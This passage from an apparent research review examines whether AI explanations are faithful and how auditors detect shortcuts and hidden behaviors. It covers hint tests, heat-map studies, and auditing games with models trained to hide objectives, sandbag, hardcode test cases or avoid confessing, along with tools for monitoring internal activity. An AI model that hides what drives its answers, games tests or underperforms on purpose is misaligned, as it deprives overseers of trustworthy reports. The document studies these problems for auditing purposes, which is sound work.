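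2. Ask it again with a hint that points to a different, incorrect option, such as a note that a Stanford professor favors it.
3. Keep only the cases in which the model switches to the hinted option.
4. Check whether the chain of thought acknowledges the hint.

Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023, biasing models with cues such as a supposed expert's opinion or worked examples in which the correct option was always in the same position. The models' answers shifted systematically, but the models didn't mention the cause in their chains of thought. Chen and colleagues repeated the test on reasoning models in 2025 with six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. In another experiment, they used reinforcement learning to make a model exploit hints more often, and it mentioned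 them in less than 2% of cases.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended the test to 12 reasoning models with publicly available weights. The models answered 498 questions, once without a hint and once with each of six hints, and switched to the hinted option in 10,276 cases. The table shows how often the chain of thought acknowledged each of the five hints that consisted of added text. Young measured this in two ways. The first used the language model Claude Sonnet 4 to judge whether the reasoning depended on the hint. The second counted any telltale phrase, such as "the professor said", as an acknowledgment and sent the remaining cases to three other language models.

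| Hint | Cases | Sonnet judge | Phrases, then judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You chose this option in an earlier conversation" | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| "A Stanford professor believes this is the answer" | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Answer key in the question's metadata | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| "The automatic grader expects this option" | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Answer obtained through unauthorized access | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

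According to the Sonnet judge, models acknowledged 69.7% of the hints overall. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale had the highest rate (89.9%) and Seed-1.6-Flash the lowest (39.7%). The number of parameters a model uses at a time explained almost none of the difference between models. Rates also varied widely between hints for the same model. For example, Qwen3.5-27B acknowledged the grader hint 96.4% of the time but the professor hint only 24.2%.

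DeepSeek-R1's acknowledgment rate was 74.8%, almost twice what Chen and colleagues had found. Young suggests that the rate was higher because the new hints were more explicit and the judge used a broader definition of acknowledgment, and that the hosted model may also have changed. The unauthorized-access hint even included an instruction to use the information. The newer rates therefore don't show that reasoning models have become more likely to mention what influences them.

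Someone who sees only the final answer is much less likely to see the hint mentioned. A rough keyword search found mentions of it in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. Young suggests that models recognize the hint's influence and systematically suppress it in their answers. A simpler explanation is that final answers are summaries, which leave out most of the reasoning.

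All of these hints point to an incorrect answer, whereas a shortcut like "outdoors" usually leads to the correct one. Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers that compared the two cases on 445 logic puzzles. DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. Omitting a helpful hint is harder to interpret, because the model may have been able to solve the puzzle without it. But a model may not need an NLI shortcut either, so the low rate for helpful hints is a warning for auditors.

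### What counts as mentioning a hint

In the table above, the professor hint has the highest acknowledgment rate by one measure and the second lowest by the other. Young's companion paper, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), scored the same 10,276 cases by searching only for telltale phrases and got an overall rate of 74.4%, compared with 82.6% and 69.7% for the two methods in the table. If a model writes "the professor says B, but let me check" and then argues for B on other grounds, the phrase search counts this as an acknowledgment, but a strict judge might not, because the model mentioned the hint without attributing its answer to it.

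A model can also make the opposite mistake and mention a hint that had no effect. In *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026) found that Gemma 3 12B chose the hinted option 71% of the time on a set of difficult science questions and mentioned the hint 47% of the time. It did not mention the hint in 48% of the cases where it chose the hinted option. These figures imply that roughly a tenth of all its answers mentioned the hint without choosing the hinted option.

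The same researchers changed how often Gemma mentions hints by adding a fixed vector to its internal activity while it wrote. With the professor hint on general-knowledge questions, mentions rose from 62% to 89%, while the share of answers that followed the hint hardly changed (32% before, 35% after). Among the answers that followed the hint, the share that didn't mention it fell from 31% to 5%. Adding the vector made the text more informative without making the model less dependent on the hint. The method worked reliably only on the largest of the three models they tested.

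Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) use a stricter criterion in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*. They tested 15 open models with up to 1.6 trillion parameters on questions without a single correct answer, such as how a county board should vote on resettling refugees. The model also received information about the user's preferences. A chain of thought counted only if it stated a decision to tailor the answer to the user. The researchers then calculated how often models followed the preference silently:

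silent following = share of answers that follow the preference × (1 − share of those that state the decision)

If a model follows the preference in half of its answers and states that it did so in 80% of those, 10% of all its answers follow the preference without saying so.

All 15 models stated the decision less often when the preference came from a tool, such as an email search, than when the same text was in the user's message. They also stated it less often when they had to infer the preference from raw emails or notes than when a summary spelled it out. In a separate task, the 11 models tested could identify the preference from the raw material more than 80% of the time, so failure to understand it is unlikely to be the main reason. This matters for auditing because natural shortcuts are never spelled out in the input. For example, an NLI pair doesn't include a note that "outdoors" is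 common in entailed hypotheses.

Some of the answers that matched the preference without mentioning it may have done so by coincidence. Only 43–58% of the answers that took a stance matched the preference, and because there were two sides, an answer that ignored the preference could still match it about half of the time. Gema and colleagues reduced this problem by excluding questions on which the model already took a firm position without the cue, but that doesn't prove that adding the cue determined which side the model took.

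### What an omission shows

If a hint changed a model's answer and the chain of thought doesn't mention it, the text left out a cause, and anyone relying on the text to find such causes would have missed this one. But the omission doesn't show that the model intended to hide the hint or that its stated reasons played no part in the answer.

A model may leave out a hint because it doesn't need to write it down. *State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) compares a reasoning model to a person who is solving a problem on a whiteboard and whose memory is wiped every ten seconds. Between wipes, the person can read the board and add one word. They would write down intermediate results they will need later, not how they got them. A language model likewise starts each new word from the text so far. That text includes the original question, which contains the hint, so the model can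 use the hint at every step without repeating it.

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue that hint tests count incomplete explanations as unfaithful. They reproduced the usual result on three small models, which failed to mention the hint in at least 80% of cases. Then they replaced the chains of thought in those cases with three dots. In many settings, this changed more than 20% of the answers, and in one it changed 60%, so a chain of thought that leaves out the hint can still affect the answer. They also found that a hint can affect the answer partly through a chain of thought that never mentions it, for example by changing which arguments the model writes down.

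They also generated many chains of thought for each question and calculated the chance that at least one of several would mention the hint. With 16 chains, this chance was close to 0.9 for Gemma 3 4B when the hint came from a professor, but it stayed below 0.5 for the other two models. For hints in metadata or visual markings, generating more chains barely raised the chance.

Zaman and Srivastava take the increase as evidence that much of the apparent unfaithfulness is incompleteness. But the measure rises quickly even if mentions are rare. If each attempt independently had a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, the chance of at least one mention in 16 attempts would be

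1 − 0.87¹⁶ ≈ 0.89

A person who reads a single explanation would still miss the hint 87% of the time. The result is more useful to an auditor who can generate many explanations, because a few may mention a cause that most leave out.

The reasons a model writes down sometimes seem superfluous. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) measured whether individual reasoning steps had a lasting effect on the answer a small reasoning model, Qwen3-1.7B, reached. Its responses typically contained at least one such step without a hint, but most contained none when the model was given a hint, apparently because the hint had settled the answer before the reasoning began.

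A hint that the explanation omits may therefore have shaped the reasoning that led to the answer, or it may have determined the answer directly. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes these as two paths from the prompt to the answer, one through the chain of thought and one around it. It also notes that a chain of thought can be necessary for the answer and still omit information that matters, or contain enough to predict the answer without having caused it. Researchers can't distinguish these cases by reading the chain of thought, so they have to change the hint or the chain of thought and run the model again.

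Comparing explanations can also reveal an influence that no single explanation mentions. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) asked language models to choose between two summaries and give reasons. They sometimes swapped the labels identifying each summary's writer as a language model or an older program, but kept the texts the same. The stated reasons shifted substantially with the labels. The effect was weaker when the models had to write down evidence from the texts, with quotations, before stating a preference.

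Researchers would need evidence that what a model discloses depends on who will read it or what the model stands to gain to show that it hides something on purpose. When Gema and colleagues told models that someone would monitor their reasoning, the gap between user messages and tool results changed by at most 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. This result gives little support to the idea that the models were hiding the cue from a monitor, but it doesn't rule out concealment in a model trained to pursue a hidden objective.

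### Do written reasons count as explanations?

From results like these, Levy and colleagues draw the strong conclusion that a chain of thought is part of the computation but not a faithful explanation of it. They compare it to a program that computes the sequence 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. The program uses each number to calculate the next, but the first five numbers don't explain how it got 42, because they don't include the rule. The program could even add 10 to every stored number and subtract it again later, and readers would then misunderstand all of them.

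This analogy shows that an intermediate text can be useful without being an explanation. Some chains of thought may still be explanations, and models do often acknowledge the hints that changed their answers. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024), by Madsen, Chandar and Reddy, had already reported that faithfulness depends heavily on the model and the dataset. They used explanations they could check by rerunning the model, such as an edited text that should lead to a different answer.

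*LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (Wang, 2026) makes a related argument about language models explaining human decisions, such as why someone took a gamble, rather than explaining themselves. Wang separates predicting a decision, writing a plausible rationale for it, and explaining it. A system can do the first two without identifying what led to the decision, so Wang asks for evidence that would distinguish a real explanation from a plausible rationale.

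The same standard applies to self-explanations. A model that labels a pair because of the word "outdoors" and then writes about dogs and fields is also making a prediction first and then inventing a story for it. To count as an explanation of the label, its text has to do better by that standard than a story an outsider could have written after seeing the answer.

Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, propose judging self-explanations by whether they help people make decisions. They consider self-explanations highly plausible but doubt that the explanations are faithful, partly because they think models lack access to the processes behind their own answers. They suggest evaluating self-explanations as arguments. For example, a doctor can check a model's argument for a diagnosis against the patient's symptoms, regardless of how the model reached that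 diagnosis.

Treating an explanation as an argument works for someone who wants to know whether an answer is right, but not for an auditor who wants to know what the model relies on. "Dogs are animals and a field is outdoors" is a sound argument for entailment, and it would reassure an auditor looking for the shortcut it leaves out. Herrewijnen and colleagues accept that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation, and they present usefulness as an addition to faithfulness rather than a replacement. That fits awkwardly with their advice to treat explanations as arguments, because a reader can check an argument without knowing whether it is faithful.

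### Predicting what the model will do

Another approach is to test whether an explanation helps someone predict the model's behavior on related inputs. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, did this with 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3. They object that hint tests become less informative as models improve and stop falling for the hints. In their test, a second model sees a question and the first model's answer, then predicts the first model's answer to a similar question. It does this with and without the explanation. Their score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation provides:

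gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the explanation raises accuracy from 70% to 79%, for example, the gain is 0.09 / 0.30 = 30%. The models' actual gains ranged from 11% to 37%, so every model's explanations helped on average. Across datasets, the gains ranged from 6% on moral dilemmas to 43% on predicting diabetes.

But 5–15% of the explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five predictor models made the wrong prediction after reading them. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a vehicle would continue and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. Its explanation had left out the victims' gender, which affected the choice even though nobody had planted a hint.

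Mayne and colleagues also replaced each explanation with one written by a model from a different family that had given the same answer. For each family, a model's own explanations were more helpful, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, which counts against the claim that models have no access to what drives their answers. But the advantage is small. The substitute explanations provided 88–95% of the gain, so most of what makes these explanations useful is information that another capable model can supply while knowing nothing about the first model except its answer.

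*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) used a similar test to compare written reasons with attribution scores. Three small language models answered questions about Wikipedia passages. GPT-5 mini then predicted each model's answer to another question about the same passage. The attribution method changed parts of the passage to find which mattered, and the researchers turned its scores into sentences such as "The model mainly relies on the following sentences". The table shows how many percentage points each explanation added to the share of exactly correct predictions.

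| Explanation | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |
| Most important sentence | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| Most important sentence and tokens | 8.9 | 8.1 | 8.8 |
| Reasons written after the answer | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Attribution reworded by a language model | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| Most important token | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |

Chains of thought helped the most, while reasons written after the answer helped much less than quoting the most important sentence. Rewriting the attribution results as more fluent English removed most of their value. Highlighting single tokens didn't help at all, which suggests that highlights are a poor guide to behavior, at least on this task.

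However, these scores don't measure faithfulness directly. Llama's chains of thought added 24.0 points when used to predict Llama and an average of 18.2 when used to predict the other two models. About three quarters of their value therefore came from information about the passage and the task. For example, one chain of thought included the fact that the passage didn't mention the office that the next question was about, which would help to predict any competent model's answer.

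Neither study tested models with a known shortcut, and whether such a test could detect one would depend on the related inputs used. Mayne and colleagues take their inputs from real data to keep them natural. In SNLI, hypotheses that contain "outdoors" are usually entailed, so someone who believed the false explanation about dogs and fields would still correctly predict most of the shortcut model's answers, and the explanation would get a good score.

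The prediction would fail on a premise such as "Two dogs are sleeping in a kitchen". Someone who trusted the explanation would expect the model to answer "contradiction" for "There are animals outdoors", but the shortcut model would still answer "entailment". A test of whether written reasons omit a shortcut has to include related inputs like this one, where the stated reason and the suspected cue lead to different answers.

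## Can an auditor find a strategy that nobody has named?

The premise about dogs in a kitchen exposes the shortcut only if someone already suspects the word "outdoors". An auditor who receives a finished model usually has no particular shortcut in mind. But if faithful explanations of shortcuts tend to look wrong to people, the auditor could read a batch of explanations and investigate the odd ones first. "Posting" stood out in the newsgroup classifier in roughly this way. This works in general only if shortcuts produce odd-looking explanations fairly reliably and sound models don't produce too many of them.

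### Heat maps of models with a known defect

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested this on image classifiers in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. In one task, a network sorted X-rays of children's hands into five age groups. The researchers altered the training images of one group, pre-puberty, by adding a hospital tag or vertical stripes, or by blurring the background. They ran similar experiments on knee X-rays and on photographs of ten dog breeds.

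They also checked that each network had really learned the shortcut. They took images that lacked the signal and that the network assigned to some other group, added the signal, and counted how many the network now assigned to the altered group:

spurious score = P(network predicts the altered group with the signal | it predicted another group without it)

They called a network spurious if this score was above 0.85 for one of the signals, and normal if the score was below 0.1 for all three signals and every group. The score depends only on the network's outputs, so using it doesn't require assuming that any explanation is right.

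The researchers then compared heat maps using a standard measure of how similar two images look. They read 0.2–0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5–0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. They made three comparisons:

- **Known signal:** the spurious network's map of an image with the signal, against a map that highlights only the signal. A high value is good.
- **Cause for concern:** the spurious network's map of an image without the signal, against the normal network's map of the same kind of image. A high value is bad, because nothing in the map would make an auditor suspicious.
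- **False alarm:** the two networks' maps of an image with the signal. A high value is bad, because the maps look alike although only one network uses the signal.

The table gives the results for hand X-rays. SmoothGrad averages the gradients of many noisy copies of an image, and guided backpropagation keeps only the positive signals as it traces the output back through the network.

| Method | Tag: known signal | Tag: concern | Tag: false alarm | Blur: known signal | Blur: concern | Blur: false alarm |
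|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.49 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.47 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.13 | 0.64 | 0.51 |

All four methods highlight the tag reasonably well when the network relies on it, but none detects the blur. Guided backpropagation highlights the tag best, but on images without the tag, its maps look much the same for a defective network as for a sound one.

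A highlighted tag isn't good evidence of a shortcut either. Adebayo and colleagues also compared the normal network's map of a tagged image with a map that highlights only the tag. For the dog breeds, using plain gradients, the similarity was 0.76 for the normal network and 0.71 for the network that relied on the tag. An auditor who saw the tag highlighted could not have told which network was defective.

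Adebayo and colleagues conclude that heat maps of images without the signal don't reveal the defect. Their results clearly support this for guided backpropagation. For the other three methods, the concern values of 0.35–0.39 on the tag count as weak similarity on the researchers' scale, so the two networks' maps differed. But two sound networks trained from different random starting points might differ just as much, and an auditor with only one model has no sound version to compare it with.

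Two other kinds of explanation had the same problem. TCAV measures how strongly a network's output responds to a concept, such as "hospital tag", defined by the user's example images. It detected the tag and the stripes with fewer false alarms than the heat maps, but only if somebody thought to test for them. Influence functions rank training images by their effect on the network's error for a given test image. They point to tagged training images if the auditor picks a tagged test image. An automatic version of TCAV, which cuts images into segments to use as concepts, isolated the tag in only 25% of examples and did not work on the stripes or the blur.

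### What 200 people made of the explanations

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, whether they would recommend a dog breed classifier for use. The scale ran from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers told only one of the two groups about possible spurious signals. The table shows the median answers.

| Explanation | Normal model, not told | Spurious model, not told | Normal model, told | Spurious model, told |
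|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

No explanation led the people who hadn't been told about the signals to reject the spurious model. SmoothGrad and TCAV lowered its median rating from 4 to 3, so they seem to have made people a little more doubtful. But 3 is the middle of the scale, and the sound model also got a 3 with influence functions. Among people who knew what to look for, only those given TCAV rejected the spurious model.

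These results come from image classifiers and methods available in 2022. They suggest that explanations can help an auditor confirm a suspicion about a visible signal, if the auditor looks at inputs containing the signal and requests explanations for the class associated with it. They give much less reason to expect that an auditor will form a suspicion from the explanations alone.

### Information that people can't see

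When people miss a shortcut, the explanation may contain no trace of it, or it may contain a trace that they can't recognize. Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, tried to distinguish these cases by replacing the human reader with a trained classifier. The classifier receives an explanation and predicts whether the model behind it is spurious or normal. The score is the classifier's accuracy, where 0.5 is chance.

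The idea comes from information theory. For a perfect classifier of this kind, the average loss in bits would be

loss = 1 − D

where D measures how different the two sets of explanations are, from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they never overlap. The researchers' classifiers were usually not accurate enough for this formula to hold, so they report accuracy instead.

For each shortcut, the researchers trained 100 spurious and 100 normal networks to recognize simple drawn shapes from two image sets, dSprites and 3dshapes. The shortcuts were a small square in the corner, a vertical stripe, and noise over the whole image. The researchers trained the classifier on the explanations of 70 networks of each kind and tested it on the other 30 of each.

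| Explanation | dSprites: square | dSprites: stripe | dSprites: noise | 3dshapes: square | 3dshapes: stripe | 3dshapes: noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.72 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Influential examples | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.87 | 0.70 |
| Concept extraction | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.57 |

All of these are above 0.5. On 3dshapes, the classifier was almost always right even when the image came from an unaffected class and didn't contain the cue. Cardozo and colleagues note that people can see nothing unusual in those heat maps. They conclude that explanations often contain a lot of information about shortcuts in a form that people frequently can't perceive.

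This contradicts Adebayo and colleagues less than the two titles suggest. Cardozo and colleagues' classifier learned from 70 networks known to have the shortcut it was trained to detect. An auditor who could train those networks would already know the shortcut. The experiment shows that the trace exists, but not how to find it without labeled examples.

Their criticism of the earlier measures is more damaging. They built artificial heat maps, some perfect and some pure noise. On the known-signal measure, the perfect maps scored 1.000 and the noise 0.965. On cause for concern, where lower is better, the perfect maps scored 0.991 and the noise 0.996. Adebayo and colleagues report values near zero for pairs of random images, so the measure evidently depends heavily on how one sets up the comparison. Their study with people doesn't have this weakness.

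### What a strange explanation can mean

Even when an explanation looks wrong to a person, there are at least four possible reasons, and only one of them is a shortcut.

| Reason | Example | What happens when someone edits the text |
|---|---|---|
| The model uses a shortcut | The explanation highlights only "outdoors", and the model uses only "outdoors" | The output follows the word even where the correct label doesn't |
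| The explainer is unfaithful | The explanation highlights a full stop, but the model compares "dogs" with "animals" | Removing the full stop changes nothing, while changing "dogs" does |
| The human rationale is incomplete | The explanation highlights "field", which the annotator forgot to mark | Changing "field" to "kitchen" changes both the output and the correct label |
| The model has a valid strategy that people didn't mark | For "A man is asleep in bed" and "A man is jogging in a park", people mark "asleep" and "jogging", and the explanation highlights "bed" and "park" | The output keeps following the correct label, whichever words change |

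The model in the last row uses valid evidence, since either pair of words is enough for a contradiction and the annotators happened to mark one of them. Glockner and colleagues' single-sentence model is an example from real data. It could reject a false answer because nothing supported the answer.

Disagreement with human rationales is less useful as a warning sign when it often has harmless causes. Suppose 10 of 100 models rely on a shortcut, and an auditor flags 8 of those and 45 of the other 90 for disagreement. Only 8 of the 53 flagged models, or 15%, rely on a shortcut. These numbers are made up, but some disagreement is normal even between e-SNLI's annotators. Agreement doesn't rule out a shortcut either, because a shortcut may use exactly the words that people mark.

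I would be wrong to conclude that nobody should look at disagreement at all.

 Disagreement is cheap to check, and it's a reasonable prompt for experiments that can tell the four reasons apart.

### An audit in four steps

The model under audit here is the made-up classifier with two cue words. It predicts "entailment" when its probability is above 0.5, and the auditor doesn't know the formula.

The auditor tests the explainer first, because otherwise any later oddity could be an error in the explanation. The auditor uses the dry run described earlier, planting a cue as in the protocol of Bastings and colleagues, and keeps only the methods that pass. The dry run needs a second network trained without the cue, because in the hospital tag example the heat maps highlighted the tag even when the network ignored it.

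Next, the auditor collects explanations for many pairs. An explanation can reveal a cue word only if the word is in the input. If a cue occurs in a fraction f of all pairs, the chance that n random pairs contain no example of it is

(1 − f)ⁿ

If a cue appears in one pair out of 200, an auditor who reads 100 random pairs has a 61% chance of never seeing it. With 1,000 pairs, the chance falls below 1%. Pairs that the model gets wrong are especially useful, because a shortcut and a sound strategy give different answers on them.

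With many explanations, the auditor can average the scores for each word and each sentence. Deleting "outdoors" lowers the made-up classifier's output by 0.302 if "animals" is also present and by 0.462 if it isn't. Deleting a premise word never changes the output. One premise without highlights might be a coincidence, but 1,000 of them are a pattern. Averages can hide a cue that pushes towards different labels in different contexts, so it helps to look at the spread of the scores too.

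The auditor then turns the pattern into a testable claim, such as "the model answers *entailment* if the hypothesis contains *outdoors* or *animals*, whatever the premise is". A rival claim is that the model compares the sentences and the explainer misses the premise's influence. Finally, the auditor writes new sentence pairs for which the two claims imply different answers and runs the model on them.

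| Premise | Hypothesis | Correct label | P(entailment) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two dogs are running through a field | There are animals outdoors | entailment | 0.924 |
| Two dogs are sleeping in a kitchen | There are animals outdoors | contradiction | 0.924 |
| Two dogs are running through a field | There are creatures outside | entailment | 0.269 |
| Two dogs are running through a field | The pets are sitting on a couch | contradiction | 0.269 |
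| Two dogs are running through a field | The pets are sitting on a couch outdoors | contradiction | 0.731 |

The model kept its answer when given the kitchen premise. A model with a valid strategy would have changed it, so the strategy is invalid, and the annotators didn't merely forget some words. Replacing the cue words with synonyms makes the model miss a correct entailment, and adding "outdoors" to a false hypothesis makes the model accept that hypothesis. The explainer's highlights predict both results, so the disagreement isn't due to an error in the explainer.

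For a real model, the auditor would repeat the last edit on many pairs and calculate Adebayo and colleagues' spurious score. Adding a place to a hypothesis that doesn't follow from the premise almost never makes it follow, unless the hypothesis contains a negation, so a sound model should score close to 0 for "outdoors". The made-up classifier scores 1. A network that has learned the cue from SNLI but also uses the premise would probably score between the thresholds of 0.1 and 0.85. A score in that range estimates how much the cue matters but doesn't settle whether the model relies on it.

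This procedure is weakest when the auditor has to turn a pattern into a hypothesis. A repeated word is easy to name, but sentence length and the relative frequency of two verbs are also cues in NLI data, and no highlighted word would suggest either. The auditor has to think of such a property before testing it, just as a TCAV user has to define a concept first.

### Language models trained to hide a behavior

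An auditor of a large language model faces a harder version of this problem, because the strategy may be a goal or preference that shows up only in certain conversations. Researchers study such strategies the way they study shortcuts, by planting one and checking whether others can find it. The investigators in these auditing games don't know what was planted, unlike the people who ran the hint experiments, who knew the cue.

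Marks and colleagues ran such a game in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to exploit the biases of reward models, which score a language model's answers during training, and to hide that it was doing so. Four human teams who didn't know the objective then investigated the model with auditing tools, and three found it. The UK AI Security Institute ran another game in which investigators had to find models that deliberately underperformed on tests, and access to the models' outputs alone wasn't enough.

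Such games are hard to repeat because people who have learned the answer can't play again. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) therefore replaces the human teams with an AI agent. It includes 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as subtly favoring Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions or giving only positive feedback to people who say they work at Anthropic. The researchers planted the behavior in each model with either example conversations or invented documents that described it, then trained the model in one of two ways not to confess when asked.

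The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model, and in most conditions it had one more tool. At the end it listed ten guesses, and it succeeded if any of them matched the planted behavior. The table shows the success rate over all 56 models, with 16 attempts per model.

| Tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
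| Writing the user's next message, with prompts from a helper model | 53.2% |
| Starting the model's reply for it, with prompts from a helper model | 51.6% |
| Summaries of conversations from Petri, another auditing agent | 30.9% |
| Steering the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools don't look inside the model, and they did no better than chatting when they had no helper model to write varied prompts. Tools that read or change internal activity helped on some of the easier models, but lowered success by an average of 3 to 4 points on models with the stronger training against confessing. For the hardest group, no tool improved on chatting by more than 2.1 points.

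Some of the failures resemble those of people reading heat maps, in that the agent had the evidence but didn't form the right hypothesis from it. A sparse autoencoder breaks a model's internal activity down into features that people can label. For a model that faked solutions to programming problems by hardcoding the test cases, it surfaced features about the input and output formats of competitive programming, but the agent then asked generic questions about puzzles and code. For a model that grew more enthusiastic during a conversation, the Petri summaries described this directly, but the agent interpreted it as flattery.

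Tools also produced false alarms. Models steered towards honesty often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agent spent its time investigating them. After reading Petri's summaries, the agent tended to test ideas such as self-preservation, which it almost never raised on its own. It also questioned the model only about a third as often.

The agent had some successes too. In one set of models, skepticism of AI regulation had been planted with documents, and the models had been given the weaker training against confessing. The agent found the bias in 1 of 16 attempts by chatting and in 8 of 16 with the sparse autoencoder. The features pointed to regulation as a topic, and the agent then asked about it until the bias showed. As in the NLI audit, an explanation suggested a cue and a change of input tested it.

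Sheshadri and colleagues score the agent against what they planted, so a convincing but false account of the model gets no credit. This avoids the main defect of scoring explanations by their agreement with human rationales. But an agent that discovers a real quirk of the original Llama model also gets no credit, just as a graph explanation loses points for revealing a shortcut that nobody listed. The agent also isn't penalized for nine wrong guesses if the tenth is right, whereas an auditor of a real model would have to find out which of the ten to believe. Planted behaviors may be easier to find than ones that emerge on their own, because narrow training leaves traces that are fairly easy to read. A stronger investigator than Haiku 4.5 might also do better.

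### Translating a model's internal activity into text

Newer tools give the auditor sentences instead of highlights or features. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained hundreds of models with known behaviors, then trained one small add-on that makes any of them describe its own behavior when asked. When they applied the add-on to models it hadn't been trained on, the investigator agent succeeded on 59% of AuditBench attempts. *Introspection Adapters* reports 53% for the next-best tool, but Sheshadri and colleagues report 58.0% for theirs, so the lead may be very small.

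They also tried it on a copy of Marks and colleagues' model, which has 52 separate behaviors that all serve the goal of getting high scores from the reward model. The add-on brought out 16 of these behaviors, but the model never stated the goal. An auditor would still have had to work out what the behaviors had in common.

The add-on also reports behaviors that aren't there. When applied to models without any planted behavior, it tends to describe behaviors from its own training set. It attributed deliberate underperformance to AuditBench models in 15.8% of responses, though none of them had that behavior. The rate was 33.0% for two models that did. Shenoy and colleagues list the high false-positive rate as a limitation. An explainer trained on human rationales has a similar fault, since it reproduces what it learned whether or not that fits the model.

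*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes training one language model to turn internal activity into text and another to reconstruct the activity from that text alone. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, so it doesn't need correct descriptions to learn from. This reward encourages text that contains information about the model, which rewarding agreement with human rationales doesn't. But it doesn't directly reward faithfulness, and a sentence could help the reconstruction without being true as a person would read it.

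Anthropic used this tool before releasing Claude Opus 4.6 and found cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues confirmed these findings with independent methods, such as changing the prompt, rather than relying on how convincing the text was.

Written reasoning is becoming a less complete record. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Anthropic's interpretability team has therefore moved away from trying to explain networks completely and towards safety work that could pay off within 18 months. Lindsey says concern that written reasoning will reveal less makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy tools that monitor a model's internal activity directly.
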